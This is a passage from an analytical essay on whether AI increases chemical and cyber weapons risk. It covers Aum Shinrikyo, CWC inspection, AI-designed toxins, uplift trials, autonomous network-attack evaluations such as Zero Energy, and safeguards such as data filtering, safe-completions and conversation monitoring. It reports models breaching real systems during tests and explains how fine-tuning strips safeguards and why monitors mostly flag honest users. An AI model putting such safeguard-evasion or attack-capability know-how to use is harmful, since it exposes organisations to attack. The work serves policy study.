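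The need for secrecy also set the cult's programmes back. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land, but its leaders thought a raid was coming and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team called the police "remarkably lax", yet even occasional police action led the cult to shelve its programmes several times.

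The Tokyo attack fell short partly because it was rushed. Aum's leaders had heard that the police were about to search the cult's buildings, and they put the attack together in a few days. This was a failure of planning that the police had partly caused. With more time, Aum might have killed many more people.

None of these problems came from a lack of published facts. The cult's success gives the facts position some support, because its chemists did not have to discover a nerve agent themselves. By then, though, nobody could have withdrawn that knowledge. Bleek warns against generalising from such a strange group, and thinks later ones may be less inept. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the literature on such weapons, notes that people on both sides of the debate about terrorism cite Aum. Both can fairly do so, because the cult showed that a private group could make a nerve agent, but also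 that money and trained chemists were not enough to make it work as planned.

### Controlling chemicals instead of ideas

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack. It bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons and from helping anyone else do so, but it does not restrict what chemists may learn or publish. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, but routine monitoring concentrates on three lists, called schedules, which range from chemicals with almost no peaceful use to common industrial ones. Governments declare the facilities that handle listed chemicals and the amounts they trade, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations.

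This system is based on the assumption that the knowledge is already widespread, but that anyone who wants a weapon still needs particular chemicals and somewhere to process them, and that other people will notice. This assumption fits a government building an arsenal better than a small group. Aum bought what it needed on the open market, according to CNAS. National laws under the Convention now make such purchases harder, but a small order is easier to mistake for ordinary business than a large one.

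People also have to check the records that countries submit. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, describes declarations ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, some handwritten. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries that submit them use non-standard formats, and staff have to enter the data by hand. The organisation therefore struggles to spot cases where one country's declared exports do not match another's imports. The advisers recommend using AI to process the declarations, with people checking the results. Money is also a problem, as the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

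The schedules also publicly name the most dangerous chemicals. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, but governments accepted it because customs officers and companies cannot control a chemical that nobody has named. Esvelt, by contrast, does not want viruses that could cause a pandemic to be publicly identified. The two policies are consistent if the main barrier is getting the materials in chemistry and knowing what to make in virology.

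Not every chemical fact is public, however. Four new entries joined the strictest schedule in 2020, and there is still little open information about these nerve agents. This secrecy may still slow an attacker, but the OPCW's advisers complain that it also makes it harder for the organisation to choose its own protective and detection equipment.

### Forty thousand molecules

AI might weaken this system by proposing dangerous chemicals that are on no list. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this with software that a drug company used to design possible medicines. The software normally steered away from toxic molecules, but the researchers made it favour them. In six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons.

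The researchers began with a thought experiment and were alarmed by how easily it produced a real result. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies to think harder about how others might misuse their software.

But they made none of the molecules. The list contained only predictions, and a molecule predicted to be toxic may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impractical to make. A chemist who could make and test one every working day would need more than 150 years to get through the list. An attacker would need only one that worked, but would still have to find it, produce enough of it and deliver it. Aum's difficulties were mostly in production and delivery.

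von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", adding that there were already enough of them. This is a good answer where terrorists are concerned. Unlike the first known pandemic virus, a new toxic chemical would have many substitutes. Aum did not fall short for lack of a chemical to choose.

The answer is weaker for a government or a well-equipped team of experts, which might want a chemical that inspectors are not looking for. The OPCW's advisers note that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. They suggest using the same kind of software to identify the most worrying ones first, so that the OPCW can prepare to detect them. The resulting list would be a data hazard, so the OPCW would have to guard it.

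### Laboratories for hire

The advisers also worry about production. Some companies now run cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and the company's machines carry out the experiment. The advisers cite a RAND paper that identified 15 such organisations. A customer who combined such a service with AI planning tools might never handle a chemical or buy equipment, so watching purchases "may provide only a partial picture". The advisers also expect automation to reduce the need for tacit skill.

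If the advisers are right, the Convention's assumption that purchases will be visible becomes less reliable. But somebody still has to buy the chemicals and own the machines. A company that runs a cloud laboratory knows its customers, records each job and can refuse one, so it might notice a problem that an ordinary chemical supplier would miss, but only if it checks. The advisers want closer attention to who can use these services and what they order.

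Their evidence about skill is fairly thin. They acknowledge that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and one of their main sources for the claim that AI reduces the need for expertise is a review about synthetic biology. Their report is a reasonable warning about where chemistry may be going, but it doesn't measure how much less skill anyone needs today.

### How AI developers test for chemical risk

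Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover both chemical and biological weapons, but its published tests are mostly about biology. Only one of the seven evaluations listed in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview included chemistry. In that evaluation, more than a dozen biology experts and two chemistry experts questioned the model and rated its help. Anthropic reports the chemistry findings in one sentence, saying that they mirrored those of the biologists. Anthropic monitors conversations for chemical risks and blocks the most dangerous content.

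Three experts assessed chemical risk for Mythos 5.1, which outside reviewers thought was too few. A panel that small could easily have missed a warning sign. If a third of all qualified experts would give a model the top rating, a random panel of three would include none of them about 30% of the time, and a panel of two 44% of the time.

Anthropic tests chemistry less than biology because it concentrates on the risks with the largest consequences. Its experts considered biological events that would be much worse than COVID-19, and chemical events that would cause more than 3,000 casualties. A company with limited time might sensibly start with biology. However, Aum's record suggests that a chemical attack is more likely to succeed than a biological one, which is a reason to test chemistry more thoroughly than Anthropic does.

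Other developers rely heavily on multiple-choice questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a standard test of hazardous knowledge with 408 questions on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. Amazon added questions about pictures of chemical structures to test whether the model could recognise a dangerous substance and refuse to help with it. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists scores for several models on the same chemistry questions, ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Beam's developers ran a trial with human participants for biology but only this test for chemistry, and they caution that a high score does not show that a model could help make a weapon. The score mainly shows how much the model knows, and much of that chemistry knowledge was already public.

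### Amazon's controlled trial

The best public evidence about chemical uplift comes from a trial of an unreleased model at Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots. The chemistry participants had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a chemistry degree. One group of 45 wrote plans with the model, and 92 people used only the internet. On another day, 45 of those 92 revised their plans with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

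In chemistry, the model did not measurably improve the technical quality of the plans. Yet in 69% of the chemistry cases, compared with 19% in biology, experts judged that it taught at least as well as an experienced instructor with a doctorate. The most likely explanation is that good explanations of the chemistry were already online, so a search engine worked nearly as well. The participants may also have failed to use what the model taught them. A trial of this size could also miss a moderate benefit, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance after correcting for the number of measures.

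People who revised their chemistry plans with the model improved the operational side, such as how to avoid arrest. Gupta and colleagues did not count this as material uplift, because their rules also required a gain for people starting from scratch. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the improvement may have come partly from a second day's work.

The experts also thought the chemistry plans written with the model were more likely to work than the biology plans. By the study's lowest average estimates, the chemistry plans had an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 2.6% for the biology plans. This agrees with Danzig's view that chemistry is the easier route, though the two groups had different scenarios and nobody could test the plans.

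Nobody appears to have published a hands-on chemistry trial like Active Site's, even with harmless substances. The public evidence therefore covers the knowledge models contain and what people can plan with them, but not whether models help anyone produce a chemical in quantity, which is where Aum's trained chemists fell furthest short.

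## Cyber: what changes when the model can carry out the steps itself

Aum's chemists could make a nerve agent in a laboratory but never by the ton. A computer attack doesn't require scaling up production, because copying a program costs almost nothing. It also doesn't require the manual skill that the poliovirus researchers Vogel studied had to learn.

A model can also act instead of advising. It can run a command, read the result seconds later and try something else without human help. Righetti and colleagues describe coding agents doing similar work on biological designs. Someone still has to make and test those designs, whereas a model may be able to carry out every step of a computer attack.

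When feedback is fast, a failed attempt wastes little time. In the earlier five-step example, each step took a month, and someone who could not tell until the end whether a step had failed needed 160 months on average. If each step took a minute, the same person would need less than three hours.

Attackers still need judgement, planning and knowledge of the target. Before models could do any of this work, several scholars argued that serious attacks were expensive because these were scarce.

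### What Stuxnet cost

Many commentators took Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment around 2010, as a sign that computers would let weak countries hurt strong ones. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Lindsay concluded that such weapons slightly increase the power of countries that are already strong. He thought that turning software into a weapon was complicated enough to make attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people supposed.

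Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 Belfer Center summary of her research, estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running an industrial plant without writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer. The attackers needed people on the ground, and *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that one of them was a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic. The staff at Stepnogorsk had lacked the same kind of unwritten knowledge, but about their own plant.

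Slayton did not rule out that such attacks can be worthwhile, since both sides valued Iran's programme far above what they spent. Her broader argument in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* is that nobody can say whether attack or defence has the advantage in general, because it depends on what the attacker wants and how well each organisation manages complicated technology. Attackers seem to be ahead largely because their goals are simpler and defenders are often badly managed. But *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards giving attackers the advantage, although there is no consensus.

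Slayton found that skilled labour was the largest cost for both attackers and defenders. If that is right, a model that does skilled work for a few dollars reduces the biggest item in both budgets, but it doesn't replace the mechanic at the plant.

Smeets, who studies military cyber forces at ETH Zurich, found that organisation was scarce too. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* (2022), which announces a talk on his book, notes that more than 40 countries had publicly set up some kind of cyber command by then, but only a few carry out the most significant operations. Smeets divides what a cyber force needs into people, exploits (ways of using a flaw), tools, infrastructure and organisation, and puts people first. Besides hackers, they include linguists, lawyers and analysts who understand the target's country.

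He also thinks commentators exaggerate the importance of secret flaws. Rob Joyce, then the head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that on any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without secret flaws. Makers of industrial control software took an average of 150 days to fix a flaw, and their customers were often slow to install the fix. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in December 2016 used a flaw that was already known.

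On this account persistence matters more than any secret flaw, and a model can persist for as long as someone pays for the computing.

Smeets's long staff list is for a government that must obey the law, avoid damaging the wrong network and achieve a political goal. A criminal gang doesn't need most of those people, so his evidence is about the most ambitious attacks, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's is mostly about state weapons programmes.

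### Testing one component at a time

Researchers can measure these components more directly in cyber than in biology, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and attacking a simulated network harms nobody. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute began in 2023 by questioning models in chat. It later gave them hacking puzzles that each test a particular skill, and then cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

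Knowledge questions now reveal little about the leading models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic skipped them and tested the model on practical tasks. The table combines Anthropic's results with the institute's.

| What the model had to do | Test | Mythos Preview's result, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use particular skills | 35 public puzzles, 10 tries each | 100% |
| Use particular skills at expert level | AI Security Institute's expert puzzles | 73% |
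| Find a flaw | 1,507 known flaws in real software, each with a general description | 83% |
| Make a flaw usable | Crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser | Used four different flaws |
| Complete a long chain | 32-step attack on a simulated company network, 10 tries | 3 completed, 22 steps on average |

No model could solve any of the expert puzzles before April 2025. The flaw-finding test is easier than a real search, since the model is told roughly what to look for. But Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, with little human guidance, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

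Finding a flaw and exploiting it turned out to be quite different abilities. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, found the Firefox crashes but exploited the flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, given the same crashes by Anthropic, had to survey them, judge which were promising and develop one into an exploit. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, even when it started from a different crash. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so these exploits would not have been enough to break into an ordinary user's browser.

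A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two best flaws. From reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspects that the model recognised these flaws but lacked the skill to exploit them, and tried others only once those two were gone. If so, it chose the flaws that would best suit an expert and failed to account for its own limited skill.

The 32-step attack is the closest of these tests to integration, because each step has to set up the next. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished three times in ten would be getting each step right about 96.3% of the time. Raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to six in ten, so a small gain at each step makes a large difference to the overall result,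 as with Anthropic's virology protocols.

The improvement came within weeks. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, and it did so in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack on the company network in three of ten.

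The results on the industrial range are relevant to Slayton's argument but don't refute it. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show whether it understood industrial equipment. The newer version's success shows that a model can get through both the office and industrial parts of a simulation, but in a real plant the attacker may also need facts that only the engineers know.

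Giving the model more tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, also helped. The institute allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so some of its failures may have come from the limit rather than a lack of ability. Extra resources rarely help a novice in a laboratory in this way, because they do not teach the novice to recognise a failed experiment.

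The institute also measures the length of the tasks a model can usually complete, based on how long they would take an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. There were only six of these tasks, and the institute had timed few experts on them, but METR has separately measured a similar rate of progress in software engineering.

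### Zero Energy

The institute's first ranges were easy in one important way, because their designers had built in a series of weaknesses for an attacker to follow. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

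Twelve successes in a row are too many to be luck, though the true success rate could be as low as about 78%. The models also found routes that the designers had not intended. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can plan an attack and carry it out, because it could not have succeeded on those routes just by recognising clues the designers had left.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It cautions that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The head start makes it harder to tell how far GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded what Zero Energy required, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still difficult. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'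 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that even the testers had not expected such quick progress.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

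GPT-6 Astra seems able to defeat a good deal of ordinary security but not yet the best. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found a flaw in a common browser and turned it into a usable attack, but with one of the browser's protective layers switched off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in the same evaluation, neither of the models tested succeeded against a fully hardened target or solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Socket warns against mixing these results with OpenAI's internal ones, which came from different tests.

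None of these tests measures uplift, because none has an internet-only group for comparison. That matters less here than in biology. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using a model often did worse than the model alone, partly because they overruled it. A novice who hands over a whole attack has fewer chances to spoil it. For someone who could not have started otherwise, the uplift is close to what the model can do alone. An expert would work faster and could probably help where the model gets stuck.

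### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public, mainly because of its hacking ability, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The company reasoned that the skills that let defenders find and repair flaws would also let attackers exploit them, so it gave defenders the model first. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity.

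Slayton's account of the contest between attackers and defenders helps explain why a head start could be valuable. She imagines both sides searching for flaws scattered at random through a large system, where the defender has to fix them all and the attacker needs only one. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds half. If the defender fixes 90% of them, the attacker is still almost certain to have found at least one of the rest. If the defender fixes 99%, only one flaw remains, and the attacker has a 50% chance of having found it. So a tool that helps defenders fix more flaws may achieve little until they can fix nearly all of them. At that point it could achieve a lot, provided that people install the fixes.

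Anthropic monitored its partners' use of the model in three categories. Prohibited uses, such as making computer worms, almost never have a good purpose, while high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, sometimes do, and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, usually do. Anthropic did not automatically block any of these uses for its partners. For later models on general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones, but not the search for flaws.

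Under this plan, the public may use models to look for flaws but usually not to turn them into working attacks. The Firefox results give some support to this line, since Opus 4.6 could find flaws that it could almost never exploit. But the line protects less against experts, who can write the attacks themselves. A company that blocked both steps would also stop programmers from checking their own code, and many security staff already complained that models refused too much. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders a more permissive model for this reason.

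The defenders' head start was short. By early May, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' advantage was disappearing faster than expected. A company can delay access to a skill only until another company's model has it, but software makers can repair many flaws in a few weeks.

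### Outside the test range

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means. The AI Security Institute also had such an incident, in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. These cases show that models can link the steps of an attack without human help on networks not built for testing, though they probably also show how weak some of those networks were.

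In a real attack, unlike in most tests, somebody may notice. The institute's early ranges started with the attacker already inside the network, had no active defenders, and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The risk of detection limits how much repeated attempts help. An attacker with a 3.1% chance of success per attempt, as in the earlier five-step example, will eventually succeed if they can keep trying forever. But if each failure has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 14%.

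That helps an organisation that someone has singled out, but it does much less against an attacker who doesn't care whom the attack hits. Someone who tried a thousand organisations defended this well could expect to get into about 140. Such an attacker hardly needs knowledge of the target, which took the most effort in Stuxnet, and can go where the defences are weakest. Cheap, persistent models therefore probably help indiscriminate criminals most. A government that wants to damage one particular machine gains less, because it still has to find out how that machine works.

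Recent attacks fit this pattern. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The attackers were faster and more persistent, and they spent less. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's head had warned that the danger came from flaws "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

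So the help attackers are getting is mostly labour. The facts were public and the skills were common, but applying them to thousands of organisations used to take more people than most gangs had. The NCSC's evidence is biased towards familiar attacks, which organisations are more likely to recognise than new ones.

Defenders can use the same labour, but perhaps not as quickly. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks something, but a company that lets an agent change its systems may cause the failure it was trying to prevent. This resembles Slayton's view that defence depends on management, and it suggests that better models alone will not fix the problem.

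The attackers that the NCSC describes mostly use cheap models that anyone can download, or illegally buy access to other models, so their attacks do not show what the leading models could do without safeguards. In 2025, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at hacking. The AI Security Institute later found a smaller gap, but its measurements stopped in February 2026. It declined to predict whether downloadable models would match later jumps.

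## What AI models should withhold

Once people can download a model, its maker cannot supervise how they use it, so anything the maker wants to withhold has to be missing from the model. A company that keeps a model on its own computers has more choices. It can delete dangerous text from the training data, train the model to answer some questions only in outline, have it refuse to help anyone plan a harmful project or fix one that fails, or have it give fuller answers to people the company has vetted. Each policy assumes something different about where the danger lies and denies some help to people who mean no harm.

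### Removing facts from training

A language model learns facts from its training text, so if the danger lies in facts, a developer can remove the text that contains them before training. The US biosecurity board wanted something similar when it asked journals to leave details out of the H5N1 papers, but filtering training data withholds the papers only from the model, and people can still read them.

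O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small models from scratch on data filtered to remove writing about dangerous biology. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms common in such writing. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small AI model to recheck some of them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

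The researchers tested what the models had learned with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Anyone who always chose the longest answer would have got 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on subjects outside biology.

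More importantly, filtering makes it harder for people to retrain a downloaded model to bring back what its maker removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas the safeguards developers usually add after the main training tend to fail within a few hundred steps. This is probably because those safeguards train a model not to mention facts it still contains, while a filtered model never learned them.

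O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run more. They expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, because the harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare. They also tried training models on false information about the subject. This worked no better than deletion and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology teaches a model biological terms.

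However, the filtered models could still use information they were given. The researchers tested them on 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers. When given the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical text and apply it. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

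They reply that anyone who can find the right paper could read it, so the model would add little. The trial by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this, because models made no clear difference on one long virology problem when both groups had the key paper. But that was one of the trial's less reliable results, and much of the worry about chatbots is about people who could find a paper but not understand it.

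Most users would probably not notice this kind of filtering, although the researchers warn that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The main drawback is for biologists, because a model that lacks knowledge of virology lacks it for every user, not just terrorists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own computers could store the missing material in a separate database and let the model use it only with trusted users. The model's ability to use supplied information would then be an advantage.

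### What Moonshot's cuts removed

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of that text, but fails for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking is a hard case for this theory because it uses some specialised facts and a lot of ordinary programming.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The company did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The table gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

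| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The version that kept the attack material scored 57 points more than Kimi K3. Removing that material took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain. The rest apparently came from improvements in other skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of subjects. A model that gets better at reading code, testing guesses and recovering from mistakes will also get better at breaking into software, even if none of its training was about attacks.

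The comparison may understate what deletion can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from the finished Kimi K3, so the cuts could affect only the additional training, and the model probably kept what Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning of training. A hacking model that had never read about attacks might score much lower than 81%.

The drop is also larger than it looks, because the released version failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the version without the cuts. If an attack required five such tasks and their outcomes were independent, the released version would succeed 35% of the time and the version without the cuts 61%. Kimi K3 would succeed only about 0.4% of the time, so the cuts removed much less ability than the new training added.

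Anthropic's research on distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, also suggests that dangerous ability comes with general ability. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation from a leading model can help another model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when few of the answers concern those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for this and has a commercial interest in discouraging other companies from copying its models, but its finding agrees with Moonshot's.

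Deleting dangerous knowledge is much more useful for a fact that has no substitute, such as the identity of a virus that could cause a pandemic, than for a skill that a model can build out of harmless material.

### Answering in outline

A model can also withhold dangerous details it has learned. This policy assumes that the danger lies in explicit knowledge, especially instructions specific enough to follow.

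OpenAI used to train its models to help or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why it stopped. The wording of a question is a poor guide to intent. In biology and computer security, a general answer may also be harmless when a detailed answer to the same question is not. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to focus on whether the answer is safe. A model can now answer fully, give a general answer without usable detail, or decline and suggest something safer. If the user openly intends harm, it should refuse to give even a general answer.

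During training, each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*. The model's reward is

*r = h × s*

Suppose that full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a good outline scores 0.6 and 1, and a refusal with a useful suggestion scores 0.3 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.3, so the model learns to give the outline. But a more detailed answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get a reward of 0.72. The formula can therefore favour an answer that reveals slightly too much, unless the safety score falls steeply as soon as an answer includes something it should withhold.

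OpenAI draws the line at "meaningful facilitation", which means answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm. These can include troubleshooting and suggesting ideas as well as step-by-step guidance, so the rule covers some help with skill and planning.

Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new training on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts that raised safety questions. The new training produced safer answers to prompts with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers to openly malicious ones. Its answers were also more helpful overall, and the remaining mistakes were less serious. These results show that the models followed OpenAI's policy more closely, but not how much an outline would help an attacker, since nobody in the study tried to use one.

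OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them in any product to facilitate the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version, summarised in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, restricted information hazards but allowed a model to transform material the user had supplied, for example by translating it. This exception makes sense if the harm lies in revealing a fact, because the user already has it, but it makes less sense if the user needs someone to explain the material or pick out the reliable parts. Quist, the classification officer, thought that an expert who gave such help had added new information.

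An outline gives a beginner little help, but an expert, such as the "suitably prepared developer" Bostrom worried about, can often fill in the missing details. Giving only outlines therefore protects mainly against novices. Even for novices, the amount of detail is an imperfect measure of danger. Many participants in Active Site's laboratory trial failed the DNA task because they chose the wrong materials or method, and a fairly general answer might have corrected some of those choices.

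Withholding details burdens people who have a good reason to want them. A model can refer them to a manual or a qualified colleague. This is a minor inconvenience for someone at a large company, but a real loss for someone who has neither.

### Withholding plans and repairs

Someone who thinks the danger lies in planning and integration might let a model discuss each public fact separately but not let it choose a route, fit the stages together or work out why a stage failed. The earlier five-step example supports this approach, because finding a shorter route or noticing failures early improved a project's prospects more than perfecting a single step.

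Models already beat most specialists on troubleshooting questions, but they are weaker at choosing a plan that will work, judging by the low feasibility scores in the Mythos 5.2 exercise. So a model currently withholds more help by refusing to troubleshoot than by refusing to choose a plan, though this could change quickly.

A developer cannot enforce this policy by deleting text from the training data, because a model learns to plan from almost all of it. The developer has to train the model to decline such requests, or have another system check what people ask and what the model answers.

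Harmless-looking questions can add up to a harmful project, which is a reason to judge whole conversations as well as single questions. This requires a company to keep records of what people ask, at least for a while. Anthropic argues that some record-keeping is necessary for safe access to its most capable biology models, but customers may have good reasons to object, such as protecting unpublished research or patients' privacy. A longer record can also clear people of suspicion, since a worrying question may look ordinary beside the rest of a vaccine project. But there is no natural point at which to stop suspecting combinations of questions, and Pozen made a similar complaint about the mosaic theory.

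Attackers are also rare, so even a good monitor will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a million people ask for help with laboratory work and ten of them intend harm. A monitor that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag nine attackers and about 10,000 honest users. If judging whole conversations cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the monitor would still flag about 1,000 honest users, more than a hundred for each attacker caught. That may be tolerable if a person reviews the flagged conversations, but not if flagged users lose their accounts.

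The strongest argument against withholding this kind of help is that ordinary science depends on it. Scientists spend much of their time deciding what to try next and finding out why the last attempt failed. They all need plans, even though most never need to know the name of a dangerous virus. Dangerous subjects also overlap with useful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that people who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against, and that scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that refused to help plan any work with venom would have been useless to the captopril researchers.

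A company can reduce this harm by refusing such help only in the most dangerous subjects. But the scientists who work on those subjects would lose the most, and they include the people who develop vaccines and treatments.

### Fable, Mythos and trusted access

Anthropic gives different people different access to its most capable class of model, which it offers under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards. Claude Mythos is not public, but Anthropic gives it to some vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. This policy is based on the assumption that the same answer can be safe to give one person and dangerous to give another.

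Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for questions and answers on restricted subjects. When a classifier detects one, the system passes the question to a less capable model, which for Fable 5 was Claude Opus 5. The user usually still gets an answer, but without Fable's greater ability in biology.

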